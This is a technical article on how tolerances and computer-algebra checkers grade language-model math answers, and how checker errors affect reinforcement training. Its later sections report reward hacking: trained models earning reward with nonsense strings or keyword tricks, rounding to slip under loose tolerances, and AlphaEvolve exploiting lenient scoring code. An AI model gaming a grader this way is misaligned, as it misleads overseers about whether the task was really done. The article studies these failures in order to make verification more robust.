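A tolerance should be larger than the calculation's own error and smaller than the mistakes the check should catch. The size of the final answer isn't always a good guide to the calculation's error. If terms near 1 cancel to give 0, an absolute tolerance of 10⁻¹² is reasonable in double precision. But the same tolerance would be far too strict for the expanded form of (x − 50)¹⁰, where rounding errors can reach the thousands.

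The error a tolerance allows also depends on the units. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of one metre if the answer is in kilometres, but only one millimetre if it is in metres. Relative tolerances have the same problem with temperature. A 5% tolerance allows an error of one degree at 20 °C, but nearly 15 degrees if the same temperature is given as 293.15 K.

Testing more points can make up for a loose tolerance if the error is larger at some points than at others, but it also gives a correct formula more chances to fail. Suppose each calculation independently has a 1% chance of being spoiled by numerical problems. A checker that requires agreement at all 300 points, the maximum in the DLMF test, will then reject a correct formula about 95% of the time. Recomputing only the failed points with more digits avoids most of these rejections without slowing down the whole check.

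#### A study that tested its 5% tolerance

Few benchmark developers report how much their scores depend on the tolerance, but Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. Their benchmark has 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. Models answer by writing a Python function, and the grader accepts results within 5% of the reference value. If the reference value is zero, it accepts anything between −0.05 and 0.05.

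The researchers graded the same answers to 670 questions from another atmospheric-science benchmark at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but the models had to calculate the answers without seeing the options.

| Model | Accepted at 5% | Accepted at 10% | Accepted at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% | 54.6% | 55.7% |
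| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3% | 44.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3% | 20.0% | 21.9% |

Quadrupling the tolerance raised the scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points and left the ranking unchanged. Ran and colleagues conclude that the models' failures were real errors in their derivations, not near misses.

This is good evidence that the 5% setting rejected few nearly correct answers. It doesn't show how many wrong answers the setting accepted, because the comparison only loosened the tolerance. Grading the same answers at 1% would have shown how many differed from the reference by 1% to 5%, and people could then have checked whether those differences came from rounding or from mistakes.

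A 5% tolerance is wide enough to hide some physical mistakes. The period of a pendulum that swings out to 45 degrees is about 4% longer than the simple formula for tiny swings predicts. A model that used the simple formula would pass, even if the question was meant to test the correction for large swings.

Ran and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate set of 67 trap questions. They changed one condition in each original problem so that the usual method gave a wrong answer, and kept only questions where that answer was at least 13% away from the right one. A developer who can predict the likely mistakes can do the same by calculating the wrong answers in advance and choosing numbers for the problem that put them all outside the tolerance.

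### Should 0.4667 count as 7/15?

The fraction 7/15 is 0.4666…, with the 6 repeating, so no finite decimal equals it. Whether a checker accepts 0.4667 depends on its tolerance. The table applies three of the tolerances already described and a test of exact equality.

| Answer given for 7/15 | Relative error | Exact equality | 0.002% (ASyMOB) | 0.01% (Xin's SymPy cascade) | 5% (Ran and colleagues) |
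|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.466667 | 0.00007% | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.4667 | 0.007% | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 0.47 | 0.7% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 0.45 | 3.6% | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

*Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker that accepts an answer only if the proof system Lean can prove it equal to the reference. Of 300 answers that people had also marked, the checker accepted 138 of the 142 they had marked correct, and none of the others. One of the four correct answers it rejected was the rounded decimal 0.4667, which the human markers had accepted for 7/15.

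Liu and colleagues count the rejection of 0.4667 as a false negative, but they argue that a formal check should not pass a decimal approximation. They also criticise existing checkers that can accept 0.99999997 for 1. The human markers presumably accepted 0.4667 because they thought whoever wrote it had solved the problem and then rounded the result.

Both positions are reasonable, depending on the question. If a problem requires an exact probability, 0.4667 is incomplete at best, and accepting it could reward a model for estimating the answer by simulation instead of deriving it. If the problem requires four decimal places, rejecting 0.4667 would be a false rejection.

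A checker can handle the second case without a general tolerance by rounding the reference to the number of decimal places requested. It would then accept 0.4667 and reject 0.4666, even though 0.4666 is only 0.014% too small. For exact answers, it can require a fraction or formula and check that it exactly equals the reference. Either way, the question has to state the required form, or a solver can't know whether rounding is allowed.

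## Can a claim be checked without a reference answer?

A program can test a final answer against the conditions in the problem, or test the equations in the model's intermediate steps. Neither method needs a reference answer, but a person or a model still has to decide what to test and express it in code. Researchers who have traced errors in such checks have seldom found that SymPy miscalculated. More often, the program tested the wrong condition or left one out.

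### Testing an answer against the problem

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. No reference answer existed, because most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, or at least had never found an exception. A computer algebra system can still check the counterexample in moments.

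The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is the determinant of the matrix of its partial derivatives. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it can't send two points to the same place. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives Alpöge's map, which sends (x, y, z) to (f₁, f₂, f₃):

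f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The system first differentiates the three polynomials and expands the determinant, which comes to −2. It then substitutes the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), and both give (−1/4, 0, 0). Polynomials have a canonical form and the points are exact fractions, so this check is a proof. Both steps are necessary. Many simple maps, such as the one that squares x and leaves y and z unchanged, send two points to the same place, but their determinants aren't constant.

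An antiderivative can also be checked against the problem itself. *Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that differentiates a model's answer, compares the result numerically with the integrand, and returns failures to the model. In one example, the model gives ¼x⁴ sin(x⁴) for the integral of x⁷cos(x⁴). The derivative of this answer is x⁷cos(x⁴) + x³sin(x⁴), so the check fails. The extra term also helps with the repair, because adding ¼cos(x⁴) to the answer cancels that term in the derivative.

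A definite integral is a number, so the program can't check the answer by differentiating it, but it can integrate numerically and compare. For the integral of x² ln(1 + x) from 0 to 1, the slides show the wrong answer ⅓ ln 2 − 5/9, which is about −0.3245. The integral is about 0.1843, which matches the corrected answer, ⅔ ln 2 − 5/18.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle in a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some require an object with certain properties, and a program checks every property. Most require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. The grader accepts a formula if it matches up to 20 digits of that decimal.

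A model could match the digits by integrating numerically or copying the decimal instead of finding a formula. The prompt therefore shows at most five significant figures, and a language model screens the answers for forbidden operations. Even without these shortcuts, a match doesn't prove that a formula is correct. If the task were to find a formula for the tanh π sum, 1/81 would pass although it is wrong, because it differs from the sum only after more than 260 digits. Wang and colleagues call formulas that pass "high-confidence conjectures until proven".

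The programs that check solutions to unsolved problems can also be faulty. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI removed two problems from a similar benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in July 2026 because their checkers were not reliable enough at detecting correct solutions. The paper also points out that these checkers can confirm an object that a model has found, but if no such object exists, the model has nothing to submit. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the required kind.

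### Checking equations as the model writes them

A test of the final answer comes too late to save the work that followed a mistake. Elimelech and colleagues' program, which interrupts a model after a faulty equation, has to find the equations in ordinary text first. It uses a few simple rules to decide which ones are meant as identities:

- It skips an equation with a single symbol on one side, such as x = θ/A, because this is probably a definition.
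- It skips an equation whose two sides contain different variables, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because this is probably an equation to solve.
- It skips very short claims and any claim it has already checked.

These rules can miss false identities and reject correct equations. The false identity sin²x − cos²x = 1 has a variable on only one side, so the second rule would exclude it from checking. But x² = 5x − 6 has x on both sides, so the program could treat it as an identity. It would then find that the two sides differ at most values of x and report to the model that a correct line was wrong. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* avoids this guesswork by requiring each step to give its operation, inputs and result in a fixed format, but ordinary model output has no such format.

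Each remaining equation gets one of four verdicts: "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". The program cuts back the text and inserts its note only when the verdict is "fails", and at most three times per question. The note never supplies the right step.

| Model | Answers interrupted at least once | Accuracy gain among flagged answers | Accuracy gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 10.2 points | 5.6 points |
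| Gemma-4-12B | 42% | 6.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 6.0 points | 1.4 points |

To measure the gain among flagged answers, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same checks on finished answers that the program had not interrupted. When interrupted, the models wrote 6–7% more text, mostly to redo steps, and the deletions accounted for no more than about 16 tokens (word fragments) per answer on average. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it solved on only some attempts. The note can help a model avoid mistakes on problems it is able to solve, but it doesn't supply a method the model lacks.

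The checker found a faulty equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. The rest may have contained errors in prose, equations that the program skipped, or correct algebra applied to a misread problem. With the checker running, 21–51% of the wrong answers in which it had found a fault became correct. Some of these might have been corrected on a second attempt without the checker, so the net reduction in wrong answers, 1.8–14.9%, is a better measure of its benefit.

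The results also suggest that many interruptions were unnecessary. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong. Even if the checker found a fault in 72% of those, only about 27% of all answers were both wrong and flagged. But it flagged more than half of all answers, so about half of the flagged ones must have ended up correct without help. In some of them, the model probably made a mistake and corrected it later. In others, the checker may have rejected a correct line, such as √(x²) = x in a problem where x is positive. Elimelech and colleagues list such false rejections as a limitation but don't report how often they happened.

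### Letting a model write the check

Sampled values can test an identity, but not whether an answer fits a problem stated in words. That requires the problem's conditions in code, which a language model can write. For example, the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 is 23. A program can check this answer by testing the three remainders and then confirming that no smaller positive whole number works. If the model left out the second test, the program would also accept 128, which leaves the same remainders.

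A more serious problem arises when one model writes both the solution and the check. Suppose it misreads the second remainder as 2. It then answers 2, which leaves a remainder of 2 in all three divisions. Its check tests for the same wrong remainder, so the wrong answer passes even though SymPy does the arithmetic correctly.

Alwani and Wang measured this effect on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. When the same model wrote the solution and the check, the false acceptance rate was 13.8%. It rose from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest, where a user would most need the check.

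Their method, X-SGRV, separates the two jobs. A large model from a different family reads only the problem, not the solution, and writes a SymPy function called verify(answer). The program runs this function on the solver's answer in an isolated process. A further filter looks for checks that are too permissive, without using reference answers. The strictest setting accepts an answer only if checks written by different models agree.

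| Test | Accepted | Accepted answers that were correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, strict agreement | 171 of 498 | 171 | 34.3% |
| MATH-500 sample, five models agreeing | 69 of 175 | 69 | 39% |
| Contests held after the solver's training | 3–12% | All | 3–12% |

All 171 accepted answers were correct, which is strong evidence, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. The tradeoff is that about two-thirds of the problems have no accepted answer. Coverage, the share of problems with an accepted answer, falls when the solver makes more mistakes as well as when the checks are too strict.

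The newer contests matter because one solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reproduce 54.6% of MATH-500 word for word, which suggests that it had seen the problems in training. Methods that trust an answer because repeated attempts agree seemed to work on MATH-500 but failed on the new contests. The answers X-SGRV accepted were still correct, but it accepted few. On the main set of 125 new problems, 12% coverage would mean 15 accepted answers. Even if all 15 were correct, the true error rate could still be around 20%.

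Using a second model family makes a shared mistake less likely but can't rule it out, since an ambiguous problem may mislead both. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* says that writing the checks in advance "shifts, rather than removes" the dependence on a model. In that paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program for each false theorem. Each program tests separately whether a proposed counterexample meets every remaining hypothesis and whether the conclusion fails.

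This approach uses the same check for every answer, so a person can examine it once. The paper's manual audit traced none of the wrong verdicts to a faulty program, but it covered only a small sample of the 4,707 statements.

### Checking a physics derivation

*Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used model-written checks to choose among many solutions to the same problem. The test problems came from TPBench, a collection of theoretical physics problems from undergraduate to research level. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and turned each final answer into a Python function. A program then ran the functions on five sets of inputs and grouped those that gave the same values, which left one candidate for each distinct answer.

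A grading agent, based on the same model, then went through each candidate step by step. For each calculation, it wrote and ran a SymPy script and compared the result with the candidate's. It graded every candidate several times. When the best candidates had similar scores, the model compared them in pairs.

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two hardest levels. In the last row, a problem counts as solved if any of the 50 solutions was right, so no method of choosing among them could score higher.

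| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model judges whole solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| SymPy-assisted grader | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Perfect choice | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On Level 5, the SymPy-assisted grader chose the right answer for six problems, while choosing the most common answer was right for four. On Level 4, the grader got one fewer problem right than the most common answer did. Such small differences could be luck, although the grader matched or beat the most common answer in all five comparisons with two other models.

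The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from SymPy. The grader used SymPy and also went through each solution step by step, while the model it was compared with judged whole solutions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that rereading the individual steps contributed too. Testing a step-by-step grader without SymPy would have separated the two effects.

SymPy caught real mathematical mistakes. In a cosmology problem, it recalculated an integral and showed that the answer was wrong by a factor of σ, the spread of the distribution. The agent used a script for 83% of the steps. The others included tensor calculations from general relativity and path integrals from quantum field theory, which SymPy has no general way to express. The grader sometimes marked down correct solutions because it couldn't verify such steps. Gao and colleagues don't count the errors by cause, but the false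 rejections they describe came from the limits of what can be translated into SymPy.

### Why substitution can't find a lost root

If a model solves a² = 2a by dividing both sides by a, it gets a = 2. Substituting 2 gives 4 = 4, so the answer passes. But a = 0 is also a solution, and the model lost it when it divided by a. Substitution can't reveal the missing solution, because the checker substitutes only the values it receives.

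Substitution does detect the opposite mistake, including a false root. If a model squares both sides of √(x + 2) = x, it gets x = 2 and x = −1. Substituting −1 gives 1 on the left and −1 on the right, so the checker rejects that root.

To detect a missing root, the checker has to find every solution or prove that the answer omits none. SymPy's solveset command returns {0, 2} for a² = 2a, so the answer {2} fails the check. For a polynomial, a factorisation is enough. Since a² − 2a = a(a − 2), and a product is zero only if one of its factors is, the only solutions are 0 and 2.

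This stronger test isn't always available. For an equation such as cos x = x, solveset can't list the solutions and returns a description of the set instead, so the checker has no list to compare. The checker also has to specify the domain when a problem is limited to real solutions. By default, solveset looks for complex solutions and finds three for x³ = 1, so the checker would reject the correct real answer, {1}.

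A substitution check can pass an incomplete answer, a weakness that Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls the completeness blind spot. Yin's agent, which solved problems with a language model and SymPy, answered a = 2 when the full answer was {0, 2}. A substitution check passed this answer, but a check that compared the solution sets rejected it.

### A checker that lowered the score

Yin also tested whether the agent solved more problems than the model did alone. The agent split each problem into smaller ones, solved them, checked the results with SymPy and combined them into a final answer. On 20 problems, it got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs. The model alone got all 20 right every time.

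The checker's SymPy code gave the right verdict in all 42 of Yin's test cases, although Yin had designed those cases. Most of the variation in the score came from how the model divided up the problems. If the model set the wrong subproblem, SymPy could still confirm that the solution to that subproblem was correct. The model could also change a result while combining the parts, after the individual checks had passed.

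A later version therefore also tested the final answer on sampled values. It caught one altered answer, an interval from −1 to 1 that should have run from 0 to 1, and the agent corrected it. But three wrong answers still passed because none of the sampled values exposed the mistake. Better translation would not have prevented these false passes.

Yin suggests that such checks are more useful for reporting errors than for raising accuracy, but the study doesn't measure how often the reports were right. It also used a single model family and couldn't show an improvement, because the model had already solved every problem without the checks. Elimelech and colleagues' models had more room to improve, since they solved between 23% and 62% of their problems without help. Their checker also left the solution method to the model and intervened only when an equation failed, whereas Yin's agent had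 to reorganise every problem before SymPy could check anything.

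## What do a checker's errors do when a model is trained on its verdicts?

When a model is trained on a checker's verdicts, false rejections waste correct attempts and mostly slow learning. False acceptances reward wrong answers, and they do the most harm when the model can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer the checker accepts. Much of the evidence is about checkers in general, including tests of computer code, and only part of it is about checkers that use computer algebra.

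### From verdict to reward

During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

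Suppose a model makes four attempts and only one is correct.

| Checker's verdicts | Advantage of the correct attempt | Advantages of the wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 1.73 | −0.58 each |
| Rejects the correct attempt | 0 | 0 each |
| Accepts one wrong attempt as well | 1 | 1 for the accepted one, −1 for the others |
| Rejects the correct attempt and accepts a wrong one | −0.58 | 1.73 for the accepted one, −0.58 for the others |

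In the second row, the model solved the problem but learns nothing from it, because all four rewards are equal. This happens most easily on hard problems, where correct attempts are rare. In the last row, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer as strongly as it should have pushed it towards the right one.

### A model with two error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a checker by two numbers: the probability ρ₀ that it accepts a wrong answer and the probability ρ₁ that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀. If a share p of the model's answers is correct, the expected reward is

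p(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − p)ρ₀.

*Checking the Checkers* gives the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and a language model acting as judge. The table shows the formula's results for a model that gets 30% of its answers right.

| | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate, ρ₀ | 0% | 33.6% |
| False rejection rate, ρ₁ | 10.4% | 16.2% |
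| Average reward for a correct answer | 0.896 | 0.838 |
| Average reward for a wrong answer | 0 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Average reward over all answers | 0.269 | 0.487 |

The judge gives more reward in total, but nearly half of it goes to wrong answers. If the model's accuracy improved from 30% to 40%, its average reward would rise by 0.090 under the rule-based checker but only 0.050 under the judge.

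If both rates are known, a program can correct the rewards by subtracting ρ₀ and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. With the judge's rates, an accepted answer then counts as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67, so rewards average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The program has to do this after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel the correction. Cai and colleagues also give a correction that needs only ρ₁, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking some of the rejected answers. With real checkers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

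Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the same two rates to predict how training ends. If the difference between the rates is positive, the model should eventually learn as much as it would from a perfect checker, only more slowly. If the difference is zero, the model should learn nothing, and if it is negative, the model should get worse. In their experiments on Python programming, with randomly altered verdicts, the outcome changed at zero as predicted.

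In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with random errors in the rewards. When they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50%, where right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average, it learned nothing. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%, which the theory doesn't predict.

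More computation may not close the gap in practice either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on school-level word problems with injected errors, and accuracy stayed lower even when the models made many more attempts per problem.

A more basic objection is that real checkers don't make random errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that rule-based checkers are usually deterministic, so a checker that misreads an answer once will misread it every time. Its experiments replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Cai and colleagues' second correction failed in these experiments, even with the true error rates.

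### Recovering rejected answers

Several groups have asked a language model to re-examine the answers that rule-based checkers reject, in order to recover the correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three rule-based checkers, including Math-Verify, which uses SymPy. More than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. They also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, so the problem can grow as training improves the model.

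The same researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with Math-Verify alone, and to 57.3% when a small language model re-examined the answers Math-Verify rejected. Re-examining those answers made training take 25.7% longer.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers rejected by another rule-based checker were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual review of 200 of these answers found one error. Most of the false rejections came from differences in wording, formatting and notation.

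Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, while the true figure was 35%. The model had solved the other 15% at least once and received no credit. To recover correct answers that the checker had rejected, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that runs only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. It added about 6% overhead to training.

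TinyV raised one model's average score from 51.8% to 54.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark with hard-to-grade answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The other three scores changed by about a point. The training problems also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose ones that had produced false rejections.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a rule-based checker with a reward model, which gives each answer a score instead of a verdict. On 750 answers to hard-to-grade problems, the checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, with a low passing score, accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. The difference between the two rates is 0.684 for the checker and 0.453 for the reward model, so the checker is more informative by the two-rate formula.

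Their method, HERO, therefore uses the checker's verdict to set the main reward and the reward model only to rank answers within the accepted and rejected groups. For example, rejected answers might receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A correct answer that the checker rejects still receives little, but it can rank above the other rejected answers, so the model can learn even when the checker rejects every attempt. In that case, the reward model has more influence than the narrow range suggests, because dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, turns small differences into large advantages.

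| Experiment | Rule-based checker alone | With a language or reward model added |
|---|---|---|
| *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, easy-to-grade tests | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Tao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, hard-to-grade tests | 57.1% | 66.3% |
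| Tao and colleagues, OctoThinker-8B, hard-to-grade tests | 30.3% | 32.6% |

The HERO results in the table come from training on 2,000 easy-to-check problems. When Tao and colleagues used 2,000 hard-to-check problems instead, training with the rule-based checker alone slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the easy-to-grade tests, from 48.2% to 47.4%. Training with HERO raised it to 56.8%. So false rejections can do more than delay learning if they are common enough.

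### Errors that a model can learn to repeat

Adding a language model to the checker can also create a new weakness. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuning the small model that re-examined rejected answers made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 training iterations, the model being trained began to earn high rewards for answers consisting of a single "{" or a long string of nonsense. GPT-4o's separate grading of a sample of the answers showed that true accuracy was falling. The best score in that run was 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% achieved with Math-Verify alone.

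Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and deliberately added errors to the checker.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final score |
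| Accepts answers within a fixed relative error | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The third row resembles a numerical check with a loose tolerance. The sum above is 79.637. With a 10% tolerance, one of the two settings tested, a model could round each number to the nearest whole number, get 79 and pass. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

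Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse, so the initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage. This was probably because the checker pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

The two keywords had different effects because each changed the rest of the answer in its own way. With "Certainly", a model added a cheerful opening and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output. After training with "python", one model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect checker.

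Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly repaired the cases where training had stopped too early, but Egashira and colleagues had to use it at every second step to prevent the collapse.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Some consistent errors are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accept some faulty programs. According to the review, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20, and the false acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps.

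The review's evidence is narrow, as its authors acknowledge. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Larger models might find errors that these missed.

None of the training experiments described here used a CAS check with a known error about branch cuts or domains. But a model could easily exploit some of these errors repeatedly. For example, a checker that treats every variable as positive always accepts x as an answer for √(x²), so training would probably reinforce leaving out absolute values. Such answers are often otherwise correct, so training is more likely to plateau early than to collapse. The 0.01% tolerance in Xin's SymPy cascade is harder to exploit than Egashira and colleagues' 10% tolerance, but it still accepts large counts that are off by one.

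### Finding a match by search

A strict tolerance gives less protection if the model can try many answers against the same number. Suppose a problem asks for an exact formula for a known decimal, and a program tries 100 million formulas with values spread evenly over an interval of length 1. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on either side of the target covers 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the interval, so about 200 formulas will match by chance. Even if the right formula is also among those tried, a match picked at random has about a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

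That many formulas are easy to produce. Let b, c and d be whole numbers from −232 to 232, and choose the whole number a that puts a + bπ + ce + d√2 between 0 and 1. This gives 465³, or about 100 million, candidates.

| Tolerance | Expected chance matches among 100 million formulas |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 200 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates requires about one more digit to keep chance matches equally rare.

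Ordinary training involves far fewer attempts. Xu and colleagues' first training runs made eight attempts at each of 5,000 problems on each of 12 passes through the data, for a total of 480,000. If all were random guesses over an interval of length 1, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would accept about one. The risk is much greater when a model can run code. It can integrate numerically to six digits, search for a formula with that value, and submit the match. A checker that compares the same six digits will always accept it, and the reward reinforces searching for a match instead of deriving the answer.

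Optimisers have exploited numerical checks in mathematical research. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly. A scoring program evaluates their output, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. This selects for high scores without training the language model.

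The mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of that paper, writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the scoring code, including degenerate solutions and overly forgiving treatment of approximate ones. One task was to find a polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The original scoring code accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Vertices crowded into almost the same spot can pass this test because their distances from a vertex elsewhere are nearly identical. Reducing the tolerance doesn't solve this, since the search can move the vertices closer together.

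## What would make a pass more trustworthy?

A numerical check is more trustworthy if the program calculates a strict bound on its own error, because then nobody has to choose a tolerance. A third verdict, "unknown", keeps unsettled claims from counting as passes. A formal proof is stronger evidence, because a computer checks every step. But a valid proof can still prove a different statement from the one its author intended, so somebody has to check the statement too.

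### Error bounds instead of tolerances

Ball arithmetic represents a real number by an interval [m ± r] that is certain to contain it. The midpoint m is the approximation, and the radius r bounds its error. *Arb* (Johansson, 2016) describes a free library that calculates this way, and gives π as 3.14159265358979323846264338328 ± 1.07 × 10⁻³⁰. The radius needs only a few digits, so at high precision the error bounds add little to the running time.

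Each operation has to guarantee that the output ball contains the result for every choice of numbers from the input balls. *Non-Uniqueness of Weak Solutions to the Unforced Two-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), which uses Arb from Python, states this guarantee and relies on it. *Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* (2026) explains that Arb adds two balls by adding and rounding the midpoints, then making the new radius at least as large as the two old radii plus the rounding error. With three digits, for example, 1.23 ± 0.01 plus 9.88 ± 0.02 gives 11.1 ± 0.04, because rounding 11.11 to 11.1 adds an error of 0.01.

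To compare two expressions, a checker computes a ball for each. Disjoint balls prove that the expressions differ. If the balls overlap, the expressions may be equal or just very close. Johansson's example, sin(π + e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), is about −1.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³, which is very close to 0 but not equal to it. The program starts with 64 binary digits and doubles the precision until the result is accurate enough.

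| Binary digits | Computed ball | Does it equal 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 ± 6.01 × 10⁻¹⁹ | Unknown |
| 128 | 0 ± 2.55 × 10⁻³⁸ | Unknown |
| 8,192 | 0 ± 9.27 × 10⁻²⁴⁶⁶ | Unknown |
| 16,384 | −1.13548386531474 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³ ± 3.91 × 10⁻⁴³⁵⁸ | No |

The first eight balls contain 0, and the ninth excludes it. A checker that treated overlap as equality would accept the false claim at any of the first eight precisions. For the true equation sin π = 0, the balls would keep shrinking around 0 without ever proving equality, so the program needs a limit. But unlike a strict floating-point comparison, it would never reject the equation.

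A ball can also prove that a count is right, because if it contains only one whole number, that number must be the count. Johansson uses this to count the ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, which past versions of Maple got wrong for n = 11,269. The same test would catch the off-by-one answers that a relative tolerance lets through.

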